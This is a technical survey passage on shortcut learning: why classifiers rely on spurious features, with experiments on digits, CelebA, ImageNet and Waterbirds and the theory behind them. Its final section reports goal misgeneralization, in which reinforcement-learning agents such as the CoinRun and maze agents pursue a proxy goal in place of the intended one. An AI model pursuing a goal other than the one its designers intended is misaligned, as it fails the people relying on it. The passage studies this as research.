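With both shortcuts available, z₁, s₁ and s₂ each supply a third of the prediction. When s₂ is removed, z₁ and s₁ each supply half, so the model relies more on s₁ and its error on (0, 1, 0) goes up. This happens when the two shortcuts are positively related in the training data, so that each can stand in for the other.

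Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, describes another way that removing a shortcut can do harm, even if the model relies on the remaining shortcuts no more than before. In Alavi's linear classifier, each feature supports a label with a certain strength. Suppose the intended feature has strength 3 and two shortcuts have strengths 2 and 4. If only the stronger shortcut is wrong, the correct label leads by 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. Without the weaker shortcut, which happened to support the correct label, the wrong label leads by 1.

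Alavi tested this with photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark. Both the background and the watermark usually matched the type of bird. Training on images with randomised backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose, from 66.5% with neither randomised to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised and 98.2% with both. Alavi proves that, in the linear model, removing shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, because the hardest inputs are those on which every remaining shortcut is wrong. Khani and Liang's regression has no such guarantee, and the worst error in the table above rises from 16 to 25.

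The effect can be much larger. In another of Alavi's experiments, networks learned to tell cats from dogs in images with eight planted shortcuts. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points, on average, on images where only some of the other four were misleading. (Alavi's paper discloses that AI tools helped to draft the proofs and run the experiments. The voting rule, at least, is easy to check by hand.)

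The harm a shortcut does in deployment therefore depends on which other shortcuts the model can use. A single comparison between a full and a restricted model measures that harm only for the set of other shortcuts available in that comparison.

### Digits, lipstick and toxic comments

Khani and Liang also trained small neural networks on two image datasets, with only 1,000 labelled examples each. In the first, each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to name the left one. The two digits matched 90% of the time. The full model received the right digit's label as an extra input. The second dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network had to say whether the person was wearing lipstick, and the full model was also told whether they were wearing earrings. The accuracies are averages over 50 runs.

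| Test group | Share of test data | Full model | Restricted model | Self-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paired digits, all** | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Digits match | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Digits differ | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| **CelebA, all** | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
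| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the shortcut lowered overall accuracy slightly but raised it on every group of conflict examples. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the overall losses of 0.6 and 1.0 points measure how much the shortcut helped on that distribution. They aren't evidence that the restricted model would do worse once the shortcut stopped working. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, the restricted digit model would be the more accurate one when fewer than about 86% of the pairs matched. With random pairs, of which 10% match, its accuracy would be 67.2%, compared with 57.7% for the model with the shortcut.

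In a third experiment, a classifier had to decide whether Wikipedia comments were toxic. Each comment mentioned at least one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "black". Replacing the identity terms with a neutral token lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on the non-toxic ones and fell by 40 points on the toxic ones. The largest accuracy gap between terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points on non-toxic ones. But the terms were only partly a shortcut. Khani and Liang found comments that could be toxic about one group but not another, so replacing the term removed part of the meaning. They also found labels that seemed biased.

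On the paired digits, the difference between the full and restricted models shrank with more training examples. This fits the theory, since more examples leave fewer weights undetermined. Khani and Liang's objection to the restricted model is therefore strongest when labelled data are scarce.

Their experiments show a benefit only while the shortcut still works. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) gives some evidence of a lasting benefit, since relatively small amounts of bias in the training set improved accuracy on a fair test set. The paper's explanation is a conjecture that an easy pattern may guide training towards a better solution.

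Khani and Liang propose *robust self-training* to recover the lost accuracy. The full model labels a large set of unlabelled examples. A new model then learns from these labels and the original ones, without the shortcut as an input. In the linear case, given enough unlabelled examples, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the full model. It has learned 2z₁ + a·z₂, which it can compute without s.

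This protects the model if the shortcut input is missing or someone tampers with it, but the new model also copies the full model's mistakes. With a = −1, it would still have an error of 9 on (0, 1). The digit results show some of this copying. On pairs that differ, the self-trained model scored 56.7%, closer to the full model's 53.4% than to the restricted model's 64.1%. On CelebA, it scored close to the restricted model on both groups of conflict examples, which the linear theory does not predict.

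### Flames, water and mountains

With photographs, it can also be hard to decide which features the restricted model should lose. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) define core features as those that are always part of an object, and spurious features as those that tend to appear with it but are not part of it. For each of 232 classes of labelled photographs from ImageNet, they took the five most important units in a network's last hidden layer and showed crowdworkers the image regions that activated them. The workers judged that 160 of the 1,160 units responded to a separate object or the background.

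Singla and Feizi then measured *core accuracy*, a model's accuracy after they added noise to the spurious regions. A standard network recognised drakes (male ducks) 95.4% of the time. Noise on any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any one of the core regions, such as the bird's head, cut it by at most 4.6. The network plainly relied on the surroundings, but they can still be good evidence, since drakes spend a lot of time on water.

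In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the dataset to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and redefined core accuracy as accuracy when the noise is added to everything outside the core regions. They also found a photograph in which the network recognises a matchstick by its flame, although most of the matchstick lies outside the frame. In another, the network mistakes a fireboat for an airship, apparently because of what looks like a cloudy sky.

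To see how common each case was, Singla and colleagues compared the images a network correctly assigned to a class with those it assigned there by mistake. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious features more strongly and the core features less strongly, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. The pattern was reversed in 17 classes, which suggests that the spurious features were correcting errors from the core ones. Another 223 classes fitted neither pattern. Spurious features seem to hurt much more often than they help, but the evidence is indirect, because comparing activations inside one network doesn't show how a network trained without flames would perform on matchsticks.

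Researchers also can't simply delete a feature from the whole dataset, because it may be spurious for some classes and core for others. Singla and colleagues found one feature, probably a mountain, that was spurious for ibexes, marmots and skis but core for valleys and volcanoes. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a flame, which is reasonable evidence that a photograph contains a matchstick, but not if the task is to recognise matchsticks by their shape.

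### A control for one feature

The paired digits show that a "restricted" model can still use the shortcut. Khani and Liang removed the right digit's label, but the restricted model could still see the right digit's image. It scored 94.8% when the digits matched and 64.1% when they differed. A model that ignored the right digit would score about the same on both groups, because the left digits are equally hard to read in each. The restricted model must therefore have been using the shortcut too, by reading the right digit from the image.

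By the definition used for the coloured digits, this was not a restricted model. But even removing a feature completely controls for only that feature. The greyscale network did not depend on anything the researchers had changed, but it could have relied on another accidental property of the handwriting that stayed the same in training and deployment. Similarly, a pneumonia network that learns nothing from the hospital's identity might still rely on chest tubes.

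The restricted model is therefore a control, like the untreated group in a medical trial, and not an example of an aligned model. Comparing another model with it can show what access to one shortcut changes, if everything else about training is the same. To show that the restricted model has learned the intended feature, researchers would need conflict examples for every other feature it might be using, and they can build these only for features they have thought of. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their own measure, core accuracy, is incomplete for the same reason, since they may not have discovered every spurious feature.

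## Why does training favour a shortcut when the intended feature would do?

In the coloured-digit experiment, colour matched the label more often than the digit did, so a model that followed colour was more accurate in training than one that followed the digit. This doesn't explain the shortcuts learned in many other tasks. A bird's body always shows whether it is a waterbird, while the background of the photograph only usually does. Networks trained on such photographs still tend to follow the background when the two conflict, even though a network that looked only at the bird would make no mistakes.

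The usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions of their inputs before, or instead of, complicated ones. Good evidence supports this tendency, but "simple" can refer to several properties, and networks also rely on shortcuts that are no simpler than the intended feature.

### Colour before shape, shape before texture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of shapes in various textures and colours. In some training sets, two of these features always indicated the same label. For example, all the triangles and only the triangles might be red, so a network could predict the label equally well from colour or shape.

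They trained two standard convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, then tried to *decode* each feature by training a simple linear classifier to read it from the network's internal activations. Colour was much easier to decode than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier to decode than texture when those two did. Sometimes the less decodable feature was harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

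The same order held in untrained networks, where colour was the easiest feature to decode, then shape, then texture. So a network's structure makes some features accessible before it has learned anything, and training seems to build on those.

Decoding shows what a network represents, which may differ from what its answers depend on. Hermann and Lampinen tested the answers in a second experiment, where each input was a string of 32 bits. The first half contained an easy feature that a single layer of weights could extract, and the second half contained a hard feature that required an XOR computation. The XOR of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so neither bit alone helps predict it. The hard feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

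The network could learn the hard feature, since it relied on that feature when the easy one was a poor predictor. But when the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network already relied mainly on it, which made the network less accurate than it could have been. Li's linear classifier, in which both features were equally easy to use, would not have switched until the easy feature was right more than 90% of the time.

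### Separating predictivity from availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) independently varied a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

Each artificial example starts as two numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. Moving the classes further apart along a feature makes its sign a more reliable guide to the class, which raises the feature's predictivity. In the main experiments, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut between 50% and 90%.

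The researchers then turned each pair of numbers into an input of 100 numbers. They multiplied each feature by its own random direction and by an *amplification* factor, and added the results. A larger factor makes a feature take up more of the input without making it more reliable. They also tried *nesting*, which passes a feature through layers of a random network, so a model has more steps to undo. Both changes increased reliance on the shortcut.

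Even a statistically optimal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, because the two features were correlated within each class. To measure a trained model's reliance against that baseline, Hermann and colleagues gave it 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features. They calculated how closely its answers followed the shortcut and subtracted how closely they followed the intended feature. They then subtracted the same quantity for the optimal classifier. The result, called the *shortcut bias*, is zero when the model relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the optimal classifier does.

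When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one that was amplified more. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. With the shortcut's predictivity fixed at 85% and its amplification at 64 times that of the intended feature, the bias towards the shortcut increased with the number of layers in the network.

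Nonlinearity also increased the bias. Networks with *ReLU* units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, had a larger bias than otherwise identical networks with purely linear units, and a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it. The linear models did better because they can cancel any amplification of a feature by making the corresponding weight smaller. Because the classes overlapped, there was a single best set of weights, and it gave the same answers however much the researchers amplified each feature.

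The paper's theory uses the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK. In a very wide network, each weight barely changes during training, and the network behaves as if it were doing regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the kernel. The kernel defines a set of patterns (*eigenfunctions*), each with a number (*eigenvalue*) that determines how fast the network learns it. After time *t*, the remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ is proportional to exp(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

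Hermann and colleagues calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a small change in each feature's amplification. For a linear network the answer is zero, because its kernel has only one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue and rescaling cannot alter the mixture. A ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

amplification × μ

where μ is the distance of the class centres from zero, measured in units of the spread within a class. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85% to μ = 1.04. By this formula, the less predictive feature would win with only about 1.24 times the amplification of the other.

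That number deserves little weight, because the formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The two sensitivities are identical until the ninth derivative, so the difference between them may be tiny. The derivation also assumes that the examples in each class lie very close together, which was not true of the simulated data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) calls this assumption "somewhat risky" for real data as well. Hermann and colleagues describe shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but an approximate analysis of two-layer networks can't establish that, and the experiments are better evidence than the derivation.

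In one set of those experiments, the images contained a circle whose colour was the shortcut and a square whose colour was the intended feature. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the circle as the circle got bigger, and was biased towards a big circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. This may partly explain why backgrounds so often become shortcuts, since they usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. The researchers found some support for this in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Covering less of the image with background, or removing the background's colour, made the network more accurate on birds in front of the wrong background.

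### How a preference for large margins can favour the shortcut

In most of these experiments, neither feature was always right. A model's reliance on a shortcut is harder to explain when the intended feature is always right, because training can then bring the loss to zero without the shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that even a linear classifier can rely on the shortcut in this case.

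Each input contained 300 numbers. The intended feature was +1 or −1 and always matched the label. The shortcut was +10 or −10, and its sign matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 numbers were random noise. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 examples with the logistic loss, then tested it on data in which the shortcut's sign matched the label only 10% of the time.

After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier got every training example right but scored below 40% on the test. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of new conflict examples. That works out to about 84% accuracy on new examples from the training distribution, where the intended feature alone would give 100%. So the shortcut helped only on the examples the classifier had trained on.

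A classifier's *margin* on an example is the size of its total score, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The logistic loss always falls as margins grow, so gradient descent without a ridge penalty keeps enlarging the weights even after the classifier gets every training example right. The weights' proportions approach those of the *maximum-margin solution*, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Khani and Liang's minimum-norm rule for regression works in much the same way.

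A made-up example shows how this can favour the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut has size 10, the intended feature has size 1, and the shortcut is right on every training example except one. That exception also has an accidental property of size 10 that no other example has, so the classifier can use this property to recognise it.

| Rule | Weight on shortcut | Weight on intended feature | Weight on accident | Sum of squares |
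|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended feature only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut plus accident | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Maximum-margin solution | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.190 | 0.048 |

All three rules give every training example a margin of 1. In the second row, for instance, an ordinary example gets 0.1 × 10 = 1 from the shortcut, and the exception gets −1 from the shortcut and +2 from the accident. This rule's sum of squared weights is 20 times smaller than the intended rule's, because a feature of size 10 needs only a tenth of the weight to contribute the same margin. The maximum-margin solution is close to this rule. On a new conflict example without the accident, that solution gets 0.048 from the intended feature and −0.952 from the shortcut. Its margin is about −0.90, so its answer is wrong.

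Real noise is harder to use because every example has some, but Puli and colleagues show that a classifier can still use it to memorise the exceptions. Its weights on the noise can be a scaled sum of each exception's noise multiplied by its label. With *d* numbers in the input, these weights raise the margin of every exception by an amount that grows in proportion to *d*. On the other examples, the contributions mostly cancel out, and the remainder grows only as √*d*. With enough noise, the classifier can correct the exceptions and still classify the other examples correctly.

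Their theorem says that the shortcut contributes more than the intended feature to the maximum-margin solution, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3*n*), when the number of training examples *n* is large enough and

- the number of exceptions, *k*, is less than *n*/10,
- *d* is at least a constant times *k* log(3*n*), and
- the shortcut's size is more than a constant times √(*d*/*k*).

The noise in a new example is unrelated to the noise in the old exceptions, so the classifier can then do no better than chance on new conflict examples. Unlike many earlier explanations, this one doesn't require more features than training examples, but it does require few exceptions compared with the amount of noise. Collecting more examples of the same kind would add exceptions while *d* stayed the same, so the theorem would eventually no longer apply.

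Puli and colleagues also tried to remove the cause. Using the intended feature alone gives every example the same margin, and they prove that no other rule in their linear task does so when there are more examples than features. They therefore designed loss functions that stop rewarding a margin once it passes a threshold. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss function. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the improvements fit the theory but do not prove it.

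Large margins are probably not the whole story. Lim and colleagues analyse linear networks trained on squared error, which penalises a score for being too high as well as too low. Suppose that the data form groups with centres in perpendicular directions. If each centre is at distance *m* from zero, the variance within each group is σ², and a group makes up a share π of the data, then the size of the weight on that group's direction is

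π*m* / (σ² + π*m*²).

Suppose the shortcut is right in two large groups, each with 45% of the data, and there are two small groups of conflict examples, each with 5%. If *m* and σ² are both 1, the weights are 0.31 for the large groups and 0.048 for the small ones, a ratio of 6.5 to 1. If σ² is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. When examples within a group vary a lot, the common groups therefore have far more influence on the result, even though this loss does not reward large margins. The large groups also have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns their directions faster.

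### Why a shortcut can get weight without causing errors

In Li's noiseless theorem, the shortcut gets a positive weight but every answer still follows the intended feature. This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues' result. Both deal with linear classifiers, the logistic loss and an intended feature that is always right. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of skew in the data, which helps to explain the difference.

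*Geometric skew* makes the maximum-margin solution use the shortcut, because using the shortcut for most examples and something else for the exceptions takes smaller weights than using the intended feature for all of them. The made-up example above has a strong geometric skew. *Statistical skew* slows training. If exceptions are rare, gradient descent can take extremely long to reach the maximum-margin solution, so the model can keep using the shortcut in the meantime even where that solution ignores it.

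Statistical skew is easy to calculate in Li's setting without the ridge penalty. Let *u* be the weight on the intended feature and *v* the weight on the shortcut. Both features are +1 or −1, and there is no noise. The margin is *u* + *v* on examples where the shortcut is right and *u* − *v* on the exceptions, where it is wrong. The maximum-margin solution has *v* = 0, since any weight on the shortcut lowers the margin of the exceptions.

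Late in training, each example pulls on the weights with a force of roughly exp(−margin). If the shortcut is right with probability *p*, the pulls on *v* cancel out when

*p* exp(−*u* − *v*) = (1 − *p*) exp(−*u* + *v*), which gives *v* = ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

For *p* = 0.9, *v* settles near 1.10 while *u* keeps growing as the logarithm of training time, so the shortcut's share of the total shrinks very slowly.

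The weight on the shortcut never causes an error, though, because every example increases *u* while the exceptions reduce *v*, so *u* is always larger if both start at zero. Weight on a shortcut is therefore poor evidence of harm. Puli and colleagues make the same criticism of the geometric analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues, which shows that the shortcut gets some weight but not when that weight leads to mistakes.

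If we make the shortcut ten times as large, its contribution to the score at first grows about 80 times as fast as the intended feature's, and the classifier gets the conflict examples wrong. Those examples then have a high loss, which keeps pushing *u* up until it overtakes the shortcut's contribution, so the classifier eventually gets them right. If we also add plenty of noise to the inputs, the classifier can fit the conflict examples by memorising them. Their loss is then low, and little pressure remains to use the intended feature.

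So Li's classifier is safe under two assumptions, neither of which holds for photographs: the features are the same size, and the inputs contain nothing else that could identify the exceptions.

### Learning the shortcut first

A nonlinear network can favour a shortcut over the intended feature even when it cannot memorise its training examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for inputs of *d* coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two coordinates, so it depends on whether they match. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining coordinates are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh batch of examples at every step.

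The theorem covers the time such a network would need to learn the XOR if there were no shortcut. By the end of that time, the network has learned to follow only the shortcut, so as *d* grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on conflict examples.

The proof follows the weights through training. At the start, neither of the first two coordinates alone is correlated with the label, so almost no signal pushes the weights towards the XOR. The third coordinate is correlated with the label, and the weights on it begin to grow exponentially almost at once. The XOR weights can grow at a similar exponential rate, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. For most of this early period, the XOR weights are far behind because of that smaller push, not because the shortcut slows their growth.

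Once the shortcut gives most examples a large margin, their loss is close to zero, so they hardly affect the weights any more. The network therefore loses most of the signal from which it could have learned the XOR. The conflict examples still have a high loss, but there are too few of them to make up for this.

The conditions are strict. The initial weights must be small, each batch must contain many more than *d* examples, and λ must be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the share of conflict examples must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar need the condition on λ only for the later part of training, when the XOR would otherwise catch up with the shortcut.

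If λ stays constant, they expect the network to learn the XOR eventually. The weights on the shortcut overshoot and then shrink, which gives the XOR weights room to grow. In simulations with 100 coordinates and a large enough λ, several units began to pick up the XOR around step 500. The network then contained one set of units for the XOR and another for the shortcut, and it did not lose the second set. This part isn't proved for a whole network. For a single idealised unit, they derive the time at which the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight:

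τ = ln(√γ / *w*) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

and *w* is the XOR weight at the start of this later stage. If *w* is 0.01, reducing the conflict examples from 10% to 1% makes the wait about 4.7 times as long. Reducing them to 0.1% makes it about 32 times as long.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had found a similar pattern in experiments. Many of their features were parities, which extend XOR to more bits and become much harder to learn as the number of bits grows. Again the networks were trained on fresh examples throughout. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the intended feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complicated as the intended feature caused some delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, above which the delay rose steeply. Even when the shortcut agreed with the intended feature in 99% of the examples,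 the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly.

Qiu and colleagues also found that a network can learn the shortcut and the intended feature at the same time. It did so with "staircase" functions, in which learning a simple part helps with the next part. This matters for methods that look for conflict examples by checking what a network gets wrong early in training, because they assume that it learns the shortcut first.

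The intended feature is always right in each of the following cases, but the results are very different:

| Setting | How the shortcut is easier | Could the model memorise exceptions? | Result on new conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's noiseless case | It isn't | No | All correct |
| Puli and colleagues | Ten times larger | Yes, from the noise | About 30% correct |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, very few conflict examples | Linear, while the intended feature is an XOR | No, the data are always fresh | Almost all wrong at the time studied |
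| Qiu and colleagues, parity features | Fewer bits | No, the data are always fresh | All correct after a long delay |

Most image classifiers train many times on the same limited set of pictures, so they can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. Training also often ends long before a slow-to-learn feature would emerge. Qiu and colleagues found that features that took longer to learn with unlimited data also led to worse performance when data were limited.

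### Architecture and chance

A feature's availability depends on the network as well as the data. The white squares that Suhail and colleagues planted affected accuracy least in convolutional networks and most in vision transformers, perhaps because the clue was the square's position, which convolutional networks are bad at using. The order of colour, shape and texture that Hermann and Lampinen found may also be specific to convolutional networks, the only kind they trained on those images.

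Different architectures can also learn different rules when those rules fit the training data equally well. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, the two rules were based on counting and on hierarchical structure. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers learned various rules, depending on their training settings and the random seed.

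Training settings matter for ordinary shortcuts too. Puli and colleagues found that adjusting only the learning rate and the *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, could change a network's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both make training unstable enough to stop margins from growing without limit, which would have much the same effect as their special loss functions.

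Even when the data, architecture and settings are fixed, the outcome can depend on chance. An experiment with *groups* gives some idea of how much. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. For example, the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects form a group, where the operation is to do one rearrangement after another. Researchers took a second operation on the same 120 elements that gives the same answer as the first for 55% of all pairs, and trained 100 small networks on exactly those pairs. The networks differed only in their initial weights.

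About 4% of the networks learned the rearrangement operation and applied it correctly to every pair, including pairs they had never seen. About 6% learned the other operation, and the remaining 90% or so learned neither. No network could learn both, because the two operations give different answers for the other 45% of pairs. With only 100 networks, the difference between 4% and 6% is not meaningful.

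In a larger run with 10,000 networks and two smaller groups, far more networks learned the rearrangements of four objects than the alternative (6.5% against 0.5%), but 93% learned neither. For another pair of operations, the networks only ever learned the one in which the order of the elements makes no difference, which looks like simplicity bias. For yet another pair, they never learned either, possibly because some answers were much more common than others in the training data.

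The networks that learned neither operation may have done more than memorise answers. When the researchers trained networks on a random 60% of the pairs on which the two operations agreed, the networks always got the other 40% right. They had found some regularity that held wherever the operations agreed, but in most cases it did not extend to the pairs where the operations differed. On those pairs, the networks' answers varied widely and were generally not a simple mixture of the two operations.

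## What do agents pursue when two goals earn the same training reward?

When a classifier fails on conflict examples, researchers can usually tell from its answers which feature it followed. They can't tell from an agent's low reward alone whether it has lost its competence or is pursuing a different goal, so they also have to look at its behaviour.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments designed to test this. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points, the only reward, for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still got over the obstacles,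 so its low reward wasn't due to a loss of skill.

### Comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour

Langosco and colleagues also wanted a definition that doesn't depend on someone watching and deciding what the behaviour looks like. Theirs compares two descriptions. Under one, the behaviour comes from an *agent* that tries to maximise some reward function, which need not be the intended one. Under the other, it comes from a *device* that reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule and has no goal. Each description gives the observed path τ a probability:

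p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over candidate reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over candidate devices d

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device, on average, over the paths it takes. Here p_agent is the probability of a path if the policy is pursuing a goal, and p_device is the probability of that path if the policy is only mapping inputs to outputs. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate goal R a probability proportional to p(τ | R) × prior(R), where τ is the observed path.

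A rough calculation shows why a purposeful path favours the agent description. Suppose an agent walks 20 steps straight to one square of a 20-by-20 grid. With four possible moves at each step, random movement would produce that exact path about once in a trillion tries. Under the agent description, the square has a 1 in 400 chance of being the goal. If every rate of random mistakes from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the probability of 20 correct moves in a row is about 1 in 16. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 1 in 6,300, which is far higher than one in a trillion.

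Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on four kinds of path in such a grid. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
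| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition sorts these cases correctly, but the researchers generated the paths by rule, so they knew the answers in advance. No trained network was involved. The result also depends on which kinds of device are allowed. Here a device could react only to the type of square in front of it. If a device could use its coordinates, it could reach the corner by following a separate rule for each square, and it would be hard to say how that differed from having the corner as a goal.

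Applying the definition to a new system requires a list of plausible goals, a list of plausible devices, a prior for each, and a way to calculate how probable the behaviour is under each. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun and their other games, they proposed a likely goal and checked whether the behaviour fitted it.

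### Moving the coin and hiding it

The experimenters can't remove the shortcut from CoinRun as they removed colour from the digits, because the coin has to be somewhere, but they can make its location uninformative by placing it randomly. An agent trained this way is the counterpart of the restricted model, while the agent trained with the coin always at the end is the counterpart of the full model.

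Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents between these extremes. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it and went to the end, and more randomisation helped further. The network trained on coloured digits kept following colour despite many more conflict examples, but in its training data the digit pointed to the wrong label even more often than the colour did. By contrast, the coin is always worth 10 points, wherever it is.

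To measure how often an agent would hit the coin by accident, they also made the coin invisible and recorded how often the agent still touched it. Like the network that saw only colour, an agent that can't see the coin can't be using the intended feature, so its result serves as a baseline. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed visible coins less often than this baseline, so the coin seems to have had some influence on it.

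Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, so they seem to have reached it only by chance. Shah and colleagues also found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

### Does the agent ignore the cheese?

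Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to move a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but location continued to influence them until the region was quite large.

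At least one of these agents still often pursued the cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined an agent that had trained with the cheese within five squares of the corner in each direction. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it chose the cheese about 71% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would therefore predict its choice correctly in 71.4% of mazes, while a simple statistical model that used three distances did so in 82.4%. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to reach it.

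Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer of the network tracked the cheese's position. When they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the replacement activity came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. Changing just one of 32,768 activations often sent the mouse to a new part of the maze. So the network had learned about both the cheese and the corner, and which one the mouse went to depended on the maze. A test that recorded only whether the mouse reached the corner or the cheese in a few mazes could have suggested that it pursued just one of them.

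### The yellow gem and the red line

The coin and cheese experiments tested whether agents pursued an object or a location, but Langosco and colleagues also tested two visual features against each other. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting mazes in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether the agent generalised correctly depends on whether the designers wanted it to pursue yellow things or lines.

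Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more complicated explanation for the apparent preference for colour over shape in this result. They noticed that the game shrinks its images before the agent sees them, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, simplified the mazes, and trained over 1,000 agents.

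The first of these agents, trained to reach a yellow line, still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as did most of the next 100. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from the red grid alone or the green grid alone, and either works perfectly in training. If it uses the green grid, a green line looks like the object it trained on, and a red line is hard to see.

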